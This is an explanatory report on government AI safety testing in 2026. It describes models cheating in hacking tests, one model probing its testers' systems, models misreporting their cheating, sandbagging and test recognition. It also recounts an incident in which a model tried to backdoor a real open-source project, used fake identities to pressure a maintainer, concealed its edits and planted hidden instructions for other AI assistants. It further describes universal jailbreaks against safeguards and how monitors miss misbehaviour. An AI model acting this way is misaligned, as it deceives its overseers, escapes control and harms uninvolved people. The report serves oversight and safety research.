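An institute can't run a trial like Hong's on every new model, because the laboratory work alone took eight weeks, longer than testers usually have before launch. Question sets and protocols are therefore the practical tests before release, and slower laboratory trials can show how much a high-scoring model helps people do the work. A low score is reassuring if the testers have brought out the model's full ability, because a model without the knowledge can't supply it to a user. A high score is a reason to strengthen the safeguards while the laboratory research continues.

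### How well safeguards hold

AISI's red team tests a model's safeguards by attacking them. The team looks for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for a range of harmful requests. Some methods get the model to answer but make its answers worse, so a universal jailbreak must also produce answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. AISI then records how long an expert took to find the jailbreak.

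AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by December 2025, but the time this took varied widely. An expert needed ten minutes to get one leading system to answer forbidden biological questions, using a weakness that was already public. Doing the same with another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

The government's press release described the increase from ten minutes to seven hours as a 40-fold improvement "between model generations". AISI itself claimed only a difference between two systems. It didn't name them or their developers, so part of the difference could be between companies rather than generations. AISI also found that some recent systems were still vulnerable to simple, widely available attacks.

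The time also depends on what the attacker asks for. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of AISI's red team described a model that took about five hours to break for biological requests but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Companies have worked hardest on biology, partly because few ordinary customers need answers to the most dangerous questions, so a filter can block those questions without annoying many people. Hacking requests are harder to filter, because a security engineer testing a company's defences may ask for the same thing as a criminal. Even so, AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in spring 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

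More capable models do not always resist attacks better. AISI compared models' scores on difficult science questions with how well the models resisted attacks in a public competition, and the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The strength of the safeguards seemed to depend mainly on how much work the developer had put into them.

Expert hours are a useful measure, but they don't show how long a safeguard will protect the public. A beginner would probably need far longer than AISI's specialists to find a new attack, but once someone publishes one, others can simply copy it until the developer fixes the weakness. In February 2026, AISI introduced a technique that generates universal jailbreaks automatically, even against the best-defended systems. If a program does most of the searching, the hours an expert spends are a poor guide to how difficult an attack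 is.

Developers can use the results of these tests straight away. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says that red-teaming biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed new universal jailbreaks and led to fixes. AISI can then measure again how long it takes to find a jailbreak, to see whether the fixes made the whole system harder to break or only stopped one attack.

Testers have to measure a model's ability and its safeguards separately because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. Suppose two models refuse every dangerous question in biology. One is so weak in biology that it would remain fairly harmless if someone got past its safeguards, but the other can answer more questions than most virologists, so the public depends on its safeguards holding. Testers can tell the two apart only by testing them with the safeguards removed.

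A broken safeguard is not always a disaster, because the model's answer may be wrong or too hard for a beginner to follow. AISI warns that its safeguard tests do not measure whether answers are correct or usable. To judge the danger, testers need to know both whether the safeguards can be broken and how much the model's answers help. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting risky biological information despite the models' safeguards. This finding matters more because the same models had made participants far more accurate.

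Safeguards give little protection once a developer publishes a model's weights, because users can cheaply remove them and the developer can't fix copies already downloaded. The test results that matter for these models are therefore the ones with safeguards removed.

A developer could instead keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. AISI tested this in October 2026 on open-weight models that work with proteins. It found that the method removed the harmful abilities and left most of the useful ones. But the protection did not necessarily survive further training, so a skilled user with the right data might be able to restore the harmful abilities.

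### Models that cheat

Testing a model's conduct means finding out what it does when nobody has told it to do anything harmful. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published in July 2026, measured how often models cheated in its hacking tests without being prompted to. It defined cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that broke the rules or lay outside the task. The capture-the-flag tasks allowed some hacking, but not attacks on the computer running the test.

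AISI used another AI model to read the record of each run and flag any cheating. AISI adjusted this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples that people had found. The monitor could still miss cases, so the true rates may be higher.

All five models cheated in some of their runs. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports the cheating rate for 475 runs of each model. The table adds a 95% interval for each rate, calculated the same way as for the hacking results.

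| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% | 11–18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% | 10–16% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% | 9–15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% | 7–12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% | 6–11% |

The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the differences among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. The intervals are also somewhat too narrow if the models attempted the same tasks several times, because a model that cheats on a task once is likely to cheat on it again. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and thought the details of the model's training mattered more. Mythos Preview was among the best of the five at hacking and cheated least.

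Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others probed the testing software for the answer. In one case, AISI had set up a task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI acknowledged that it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

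When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or forbidden, they did not reliably report the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some mentioned what they had done but described it as allowed, and AISI thought they might have misunderstood the rules. Press reports took the results to mean that most of the models would not admit to cheating. In either case, testers cannot rely on asking a model whether it cheated.

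The models' written reasoning wasn't dependable either, because they often cheated without mentioning it there. Claude Opus 4.7 sets how much reasoning it writes, and it rarely wrote any for the step in which it cheated. In other cases, a model reasoned about whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the study because it didn't have their full reasoning.

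Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. If the model copies a solution from the internet, the tester may record a successful hack when the model has only shown that it can search. Counting every cheating run as a failure can understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. The safest course is to close the loophole and run the task again, but testers often lack the time before a launch. According to AISI, cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol significantly affected METR's evaluation of it.

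AISI staff read the records of runs by hand before the institute publishes any measurement of ability. AISI knows of no successful cheating that has inflated its published results, but it can't rule out cheating that nobody noticed. The American centre has found the same problem. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) describes a tool the centre built to search the records of its past tests for cheating. Such tools are becoming necessary because a long hacking run can produce millions of words, too many for a person to read in the time available.

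AISI also tests models' conduct directly. Before GPT-6 Astra was released, AISI checked it for unauthorised attacks. Another AI model simulated everything Astra saw, including websites and replies from other people, so Astra's actions could not reach a real target. Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026). It created fake identities and added malicious code to simulated open-source projects. AISI found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

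The 29.2% does not predict how often Astra would do this in ordinary use, because AISI chose situations that gave the model a realistic incentive to attack and turned off the filters that might have blocked it. The comparison with the older models is more informative, because a developer would hope such behaviour becomes rarer with each new model.

### Underperforming and recognising a test

A model might also do badly in a test on purpose, perhaps to avoid delaying its release. Researchers call this sandbagging. Unlike cheating, which usually makes a model look more capable than it is, sandbagging hides its capabilities, so a developer could release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

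Models can underperform when told to, and AISI found that even open-weight models several generations behind the best could do so subtly. There was much less evidence that models did it unprompted. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of its past tests and found no case of a model writing that it intended to underperform. The search covered models released up to late 2025 and could find only the kinds of underperformance the monitor could recognise. OpenAI's monitors have since missed underperformance in Astra.

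Testers look for sandbagging mainly by examining what the model writes and does, or by using a probe, a small program trained to recognise signs of deception in the model's internal activity. In AISI's experiments with small models, probes worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while monitors that read the output became less accurate as the tasks got harder. Both methods did worse with a larger model on a complicated task that involved using tools. Sandbagging is difficult to detect on hard tasks partly because models make more genuine mistakes on them, and deliberate mistakes can look just the same. Probes also need access to the model's internal activity, which developers of closed models rarely give.

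Testers can partly guard against a model hiding its abilities by comparing results that ought to agree. If a model writes excellent software but fails simple hacking tasks that need the same skills, they have a reason to investigate. They can also train the model briefly on similar tasks and see whether its score rises by more than that training could explain. Neither check proves that the model was hiding something, but either could lead an institute not to accept a low score.

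A model can also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently without trying to fail. In a few of the 2,700 records, models noticed the test and changed what they did. By December 2026, OpenAI was reporting that its newer models could often tell when they were being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that notices may give the answers it expects the testers to want. This is a particular problem for tests of conduct, because good behaviour during a test is then weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. If Astra recognised that AISI's simulated world was fake, it may have attacked targets that it would have left alone in reality.

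Models can recognise a test environment from details such as unrealistic data or tools that respond oddly. In April 2026, AISI described putting an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sealed-off part of its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent worked out which organisation it was in, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. A model that can do this will probably also notice if a simulated company network has no staff or ordinary email.

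Making the simulation more realistic helps, but each new model may notice clues that the last one missed. Testers can run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the model's behaviour. They can also search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, though a model may notice without writing it down. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), AISI's tests before release show that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

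OpenAI also watches its models during training and while its own staff use them, and has AI agents search for misbehaviour. Records of this staff use may be the best evidence of how a model normally behaves, because real work is harder for a model to mistake for a test. A government institute has these records only if the developer hands them over, so an institute that wants to judge a model's conduct should ask for them as well as for access to the model.

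## Keeping a dangerous test contained

A realistic hacking test gives a model much of what a real attacker would have, including a command line, attack software, hours of computing time and sometimes an internet connection. Testers usually switch off the model's hacking filters too. But these tools work just as well on computers outside the test. Testers would learn less about the model if they took the tools away, so they have to make sure the model can use them only on the intended targets. In July 2026 AISI failed to do this, and two of the models it was testing took action against real people and organisations.

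### The July 2026 incident

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an environment isolated from AISI's other systems but connected to the internet. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and because a capable human attacker would have it too. This access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time.

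Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions during one long effort.

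That agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software and propose changes to it. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted its code, and created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). As part of the same effort, the agent sent real people messages and files, some of them harmful. It also planted hidden instructions where it expected other people's AI coding assistants to read and follow them.

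One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used what it had left behind. The runs were therefore not independent, so Mythos 5's rate of nine in 43 may overstate how often it would do this in a fresh test. None of the other five models did anything similar in their 44 combined runs, but that is too few to show that they never would.

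The most serious attempts failed. A maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused to approve it, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some of the actions had limited effects. It acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were careful.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. The testers began reading the agent's records within minutes and found the malicious code. Within about an hour, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. It also disabled staff access to the most capable models. The unauthorised activity had begun three days before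 AISI noticed it, and the delay might have been longer if the agent hadn't used Tor.

AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users they had contacted, and it published its report on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed incidents that summer and autumn in which their models had acted against real systems. Out-Law, a legal news service, noted that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. That doesn't explain AISI's report well, because AISI has no models to sell and the report described AISI's own mistakes.

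### Why the agents went beyond the task

The agents were trying to solve the challenge, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude it couldn't succeed without going outside the intended task. AISI thinks a nearly impossible task can make a model more likely to break the rules. But this is only a partial explanation, because agents in other runs behaved the same way even with the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly.

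AISI had not told the agents to avoid real people or to limit their use of the internet. It had considered open access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had some warning, because one model had tried to get into AISI's own testing systems in a study of cheating that AISI published on 21 July, four days before the first unauthorised action. AISI had also published a benchmark in March that measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox, but the agents in July did not need to break out because AISI had given them an internet connection.

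Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI examined whether this was an honest mistake. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary so that the model doesn't run out of room. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access.

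With about four such facts in the summary, Mythos 5, when asked, usually described the attack as out of scope and harmful to a real person. But when the researchers let it carry on with the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with 16 facts in the summary.

The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%). The explicit ban helped a great deal, and it might work better in the original instructions than in a summary written partway through. Because these runs began when the model was already about to attack, they don't show how often a ban would fail in a new test. But an institute that runs hundreds of tests can't rely on an instruction that models sometimes ignore.

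Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for Claude in the project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use Claude and keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. Their evidence for this cause is indirect, because they did not have the details of Anthropic's training.

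They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether the behaviour was more widespread. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's newer models did so rarely or, like Claude Opus 5.5, never.

The lower rates are encouraging, but they don't justify weaker containment. The newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, which may be why they behaved well. GPT-5.5 also had a rate of zero, but the reasons it wrote for stopping were mostly practical obstacles, so it might go further in a test where an attack was easier.

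### The pause and the three changes

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident and promised to make three changes before resuming them. On 1 October it said it had made all three and could resume most of its testing.

The first change was tighter control of internet access. AISI already limited what agents could reach in its other tests, but on cyber ranges it had given them open access by default. Testers must now justify any access they grant. A network control can let an agent download a tool from an approved site but stop it from creating an account or uploading code. GitHub is a difficult case because it is a normal place to get security tools and was also where the agent attacked the project. Still, this is probably the most important of the three changes, because the controls block a connection even if the model treats its target as imaginary.

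AISI also introduced monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope while the test is running. In July its security team had relied on general monitoring, which detected the activity only after the agent had contacted real people. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned that detection after the fact would not be enough (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

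A live monitor can still make mistakes, especially if it relies on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic studied a similar incident in one of its own tests and found that its monitor, which checks records afterwards, would probably have missed it because Mythos 5's reasoning made its actions sound acceptable. A monitor that compares each action with a list of permitted targets would be less prone to this error. In AISI's case, the alert came from network traffic, not from anything the model had written.

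The third change was to test design. AISI promised to check that each task is correctly described and that a model can solve it by the intended route. This should remove one cause of the July incident and will also make the scores more reliable, since failing an impossible task doesn't measure a model's ability. Designers must also assume that a capable model may act outside its task, and limit what it could do before the test begins. AISI (2026) later wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

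The NCSC helped AISI's teams strengthen their security and improve how they make decisions about risk during tests.

AISI described the October changes as a first phase, and it could not resume all of its testing at once. In August it had also promised to check its past tests for similar unnoticed behaviour. This could matter because open internet access had been common in its hacking tests and the July activity went undetected for three days. METR agreed to review the incident independently, and AISI was sharing the records with it by late October.

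### Does a closed test understate the danger?

An attacker with an internet connection can read about a newly discovered flaw, download a tool to exploit it, rent a server and send an employee a convincing email. A model tested without internet access can do none of this. It might fail the test and still be dangerous in practice, so a government that saw only the score could be falsely reassured.

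How much a test without internet access understates a model's ability depends on what the model would have used the internet for. If it mainly needs standard tools, testers can install them beforehand, and the result will be little affected. Information about software flaws is harder to replace, because testers would have to guess what the model would look up. To test whether a model can trick people into letting it into a network, an institute can use simulated employees or volunteers, but it can't let the model try to trick strangers.

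AISI aims to keep its tests realistic by building network controls that preserve the features a test needs and by allowing internet access where testers can justify it. Anthropic confirmed in October that internet access was no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests. This is a sensible compromise, but AISI still needs to measure how much realism is lost. It could run the same model on the same range with and without controlled access and publish the difference in scores, much as it already reports scores at several computing budgets.

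A closed test also stops models from looking up solutions online, as some did in AISI's hacking tasks. The best models may not need much outside help. AISI published GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on its hardest range two months after announcing the new controls. If those controls applied to the runs, they can't have hindered the model much. They might hinder a weaker model more if it needs to look things up.

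Testers can also simulate the internet, as Järviniemi and colleagues did, but models may notice. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each of the other models. Noticing matters less for tests of hacking ability than for tests of conduct, because a model that breaks into a realistic simulated network has shown the skill even if it knows the network is fake.

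Models can also mistake the real world for a simulation. In 0.76% of the internal use it examined, OpenAI found signs that a model thought it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model says nothing around it is real.

When realism and containment conflict, an institute should choose containment. It can warn readers that a closed test may understate a model's ability and try to estimate by how much. The people Mythos 5 contacted had not agreed to take part in a test, and a warning in the results would not have protected them.

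### What to ask before a test begins

On 12 November 2026 the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, which covers tests that give AI agents tools or network access, or that reduce a model's safeguards. It warns organisations not to rely only on prompts or on the model's built-in protections. It also recommends limited permissions, passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearsed emergency shutdowns. Taken together with AISI's experience, the guidance suggests that a reviewer should ask:

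- What does the agent need from the internet, and could the testers provide it offline?
- If the agent ignores all its instructions, which real people and systems can it reach?
- Which accounts, passwords and keys will it have, and how quickly can someone cancel them?
- Has anyone solved the task by the intended route, using the same instructions the agent will get?
- Who or what will watch the test as it runs, and will they check the agent's actions as well as its reasoning?
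- Can an agent leave messages or accounts behind for other agents to use?
- Who can stop every run at once, and have they practised doing it?
- Is this model more capable than the ones for which the institute last approved the set-up?

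## Reporting the results and deciding on release

Testers usually give their results privately to the model's developer first. Ministers and security officials often hear at about the same time, and the public hears weeks or months later, if at all. The developer's engineers need the exact wording of an attack that got past a filter so they can repair it, while ministers need to know which networks are at risk and how soon. A public report should leave out the wording of the attack but explain the method well enough for other researchers to judge the result.

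The developer then decides whether to change the model, its safeguards or its launch date. No British or American law requires government approval before a launch, but in June 2026 the US government stopped one model days after its release and slowed down another.

### Repairs and delayed launches

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes the clearest case of a government finding that led to a repair. It involved ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. The American centre, then called CAISI, had early access to the product in July 2025 and continued testing it after launch. It found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them with a hijacking attack, in which an attacker plants text that gives an AI agent new instructions when the agent reads it. The combined attack, which worked about half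 the time, let the attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning about them.

In this case, the finding almost certainly caused the change, because the flaws were specific, the company fixed them quickly, and companies have little reason to invent flaws in their own products. But customers were already using ChatGPT Agent, so the test shortened their exposure to the flaws but did not prevent it.

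AISI has had a similar effect on safeguards. In the same account, OpenAI wrote that AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. Some led to engineering fixes and others to further training for the filters. Anthropic described a bigger change in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Government testers had worked with several versions of its filters, some before launch, and had found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful requests by encoding them. Anthropic said it restructured its safeguards as a result, instead of only blocking that attack.

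The evidence for these changes is good but not as strong, because it comes largely from the companies themselves. Neither published how long its safeguards held out before and after the repairs. Both companies also gain from showing that voluntary testing works, since this weakens the case for making it compulsory. But they were admitting to faults, and AISI has given a similar account of the fixes.

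Examples of an institute's finding delaying a launch are much harder to find. Anthropic had already announced that it would hold back Claude Mythos Preview when AISI published its evaluation of the model. AISI may have shared its results privately before the announcement, but no public evidence shows that they affected the decision. The August 2026 warning about GPT-6 Astra also came from the model's developer, OpenAI.

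OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 because the US government asked it to, as the company said at the time. A government test may have prompted the request, but OpenAI mentioned only that it had shown officials its plans and what the models could do.

### What the public gets to see

AISI publishes named results for many of the models whose hacking ability it tests, but the time it takes varies widely. Its evaluation of Mythos Preview came out within about a week of Anthropic's announcement, while its results for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest range took almost three months. AISI is less open about its tests of safeguards. It didn't name the system whose biological protections it broke in ten minutes, so customers couldn't avoid that system and its developer faced no public pressure to improve it. But naming the system would also have told attackers which one to target.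 AISI could reduce that risk by naming systems after their developers have fixed the weakness.

AISI sometimes announces a test in advance. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, that when AISI published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking, it said it would test Kimi K3 the same way once the weights were out. Announcing a test makes it harder for an institute to quietly drop an unwelcome result.

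A week after the June executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI, the US testing centre, to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story, which relied on unnamed sources. CAISI was expected to keep testing and to share its findings inside the government. The White House did not deny the report when the Journal asked. Its spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

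The pause, if it lasted, did not cover Chinese models. CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July. In a 21-page assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI compared the model's abilities, security and safeguards with those of earlier American and Chinese models, and set out its test methods in appendices. NIST's list of CAISI's recent publications also includes guidance on testing methods and an agreement to help evaluate AI systems that federal agencies buy.

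Even the reports on Chinese models have become narrower. The administration's AI Action Plan told CAISI to study whether these models follow the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and to publish the results as appropriate. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing this material in a letter to the commerce secretary on 13 August. He also asked why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies, and requested answers by 1 September.

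Ted Budd, a Republican senator, had already asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as it could. In his letter, reproduced in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he supported the NSA's role in testing. But he argued that CAISI's public findings help other researchers, and that its work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

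Because CAISI publishes faults mainly in Chinese models, a hospital choosing between a Chinese and an American model can read a federal assessment of the Chinese model but perhaps not of the American one. Foreign readers may also suspect that the reports are meant to help American companies sell their models, even when the measurements are sound. CAISI partly addresses these problems by including American models in its comparisons, but a comparison score gives a buyer much less information than a full assessment.

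### The framework for early access

Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials met the 1 August deadline for finishing the voluntary framework the June order called for, but that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

On 4 August officials briefed a handful of technology companies on the White House's AI framework and told them its text would stay private. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) also reported that the officials were planning a public event to promote it. Forlini (2026) reported that only companies that might take part would learn the details.

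A few details became public. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the tests are meant to measure how well a model can attack computer systems, and that the government invites developers to take part. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework was also due to exempt lower-cost "open" models. An exemption spares small developers a process they may not have the staff for. But a review before release matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because nobody can recall open-weight models once they are released. Whether the exemption is reasonable depends on how officials define "lower-cost", and outsiders can't check that definition.

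On 1 September, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act to get the text published. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) complained that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or the public. A week later, more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the president. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), conceded there might be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework but asked him to publish the rest.

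The US government's AI testing framework was still unpublished on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it that day, including which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The question about sharing matters to AISI, which had just lost and regained its early access to American models. On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office told Protect Democracy that it would release nothing. The office had agreed with the group in September on how to handle the request, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government was still withholding the framework in early November, and no ruling on its reasons had emerged.

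The refusal came with an index describing each document, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarised. There are 30 records, with 60 pages between them:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July 2026. The government withheld it on grounds of national security, a law on sharing information about cyber threats, and the confidentiality of official advice.
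- A draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, also takes up seven pages. The government named this draft as its only record on the legal authority for the framework, and withheld it as confidential advice.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, mostly emails, naming the trusted partners who could have a model before its release. The government said it had drawn the names from confidential customer lists.

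The earliest of these messages is from 25 June, the day before OpenAI began its limited launch of GPT-5.6 and more than a month before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore approving recipients of a model before they had finished writing the rules for doing so.

### How much should stay secret?

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test tasks and for any unpatched flaws a model finds, because publishing either could help an attacker. The exact threshold for a "covered" model is also worth keeping secret, since a company could otherwise tune a model to score just below it.

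Whether to publish the names of trusted partners is harder to decide. An attacker trying to steal a powerful hacking model might target one of the smaller organisations that have it, and a published list would identify them. Companies also have a fair commercial reason to keep customer lists private. But secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the example of a government that secretly treats the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened. Publishing the number and types of partners would reduce the worry, and an inspector from outside the White House could check the names in private.

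Secrecy is hardest to justify for the procedure. Developers need to know which models the framework covers, how long a review can take, who makes the decision and how to dispute it. None of this would help anyone break into a network. Test questions would probably take up little of the seven-page document, especially since the order put the benchmark in a separate classified process. Most of the framework may therefore be procedure, which is the easiest part to publish.

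Hiding the procedure also makes the scheme less effective. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they know little about. Officials had generally left out smaller and open-source developers, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported the coalition's argument that this strengthens the biggest companies. Smaller rivals have to guess how the review works, so they can't plan a launch around it as the biggest companies can.

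Openness also helps people find mistakes. AISI's readers could judge the limits of its early cyber ranges. A classified test may have similar weaknesses, but only a few officials could notice them, and some of them will have designed the test. TechRadar reported that the White House has defended keeping some aspects of the evaluation secret, which is a much narrower position than withholding all 60 pages.

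Cyber security already has a workable compromise for disclosing flaws. Researchers who find a flaw in software commonly give the supplier about 90 days to repair it, then publish the details. Governments could handle test results similarly by telling the developer at once, warning defenders while repairs are under way, and publishing a report once the danger has passed. They need not delay publishing the procedure for deciding on a release.

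### Does the American system amount to licensing?

A licensing system requires a company to get permission before it sells something. Normally a law sets out what the company has to show, who decides, and how to appeal. Critics of the American arrangements argue that developers now need permission but have none of these protections.

Their main evidence comes from June 2026. Anthropic had let the government preview Fable 5, a general-use model, and worked with officials to reduce its risks. Within days of the launch, the Commerce Department cited reports that users could bypass the safeguards and use the model for hacking. On 12 June it used its export control powers to order Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using the model, and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were American, so it cut off all users. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm,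 describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

The controls also covered Mythos 5, Anthropic's stronger model for selected users. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic negotiated rather than going to court. It has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect information about users' citizenship. A similar order might therefore cut off only foreigners, making it less disruptive for Americans and perhaps easier for the government to use.

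OpenAI's experience looks even more like licensing. It had planned to give everyone access to GPT-5.6 but began on 26 June with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government towards general release. According to Stratfor, OpenAI complied with the government's request to limit access but said the practice should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light" for a broad launch.

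The critics come from across the political spectrum. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation complained in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) warned that a government with such power would probably punish companies it disliked. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

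The administration replies that the framework is voluntary and that it balances keeping America's lead in AI with protecting important networks. The order does rule out reading its section on testing as authority for compulsory licensing, but it doesn't take away powers that the Commerce Department already had under export law. The department could therefore restrict Fable 5 without breaching the order. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access to the models, has taken the government to court over whether export law allows this.

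Anthropic had cooperated before the launch, and the government shut its model down anyway. The case is therefore better evidence that cooperation doesn't protect a company than of an implicit threat to punish companies that refuse. The Center for American Progress writes that the administration was punishing companies for not complying with its requests, but it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Its main objection is to a president using this power without clear rules, disclosure or court review.

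Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, defended the voluntary scheme shortly before Trump signed the order. They accepted that it could slow down launches, let officials favour some companies over others, and become a template for a compulsory scheme. David Sacks had reportedly warned the president that it could turn into licensing. But they supported it despite these risks, because without a formal scheme the government would still get involved, through private contacts and on terms that changed from case to case. That fairly describes what happened in June, when the order was in force but the framework didn't yet exist.

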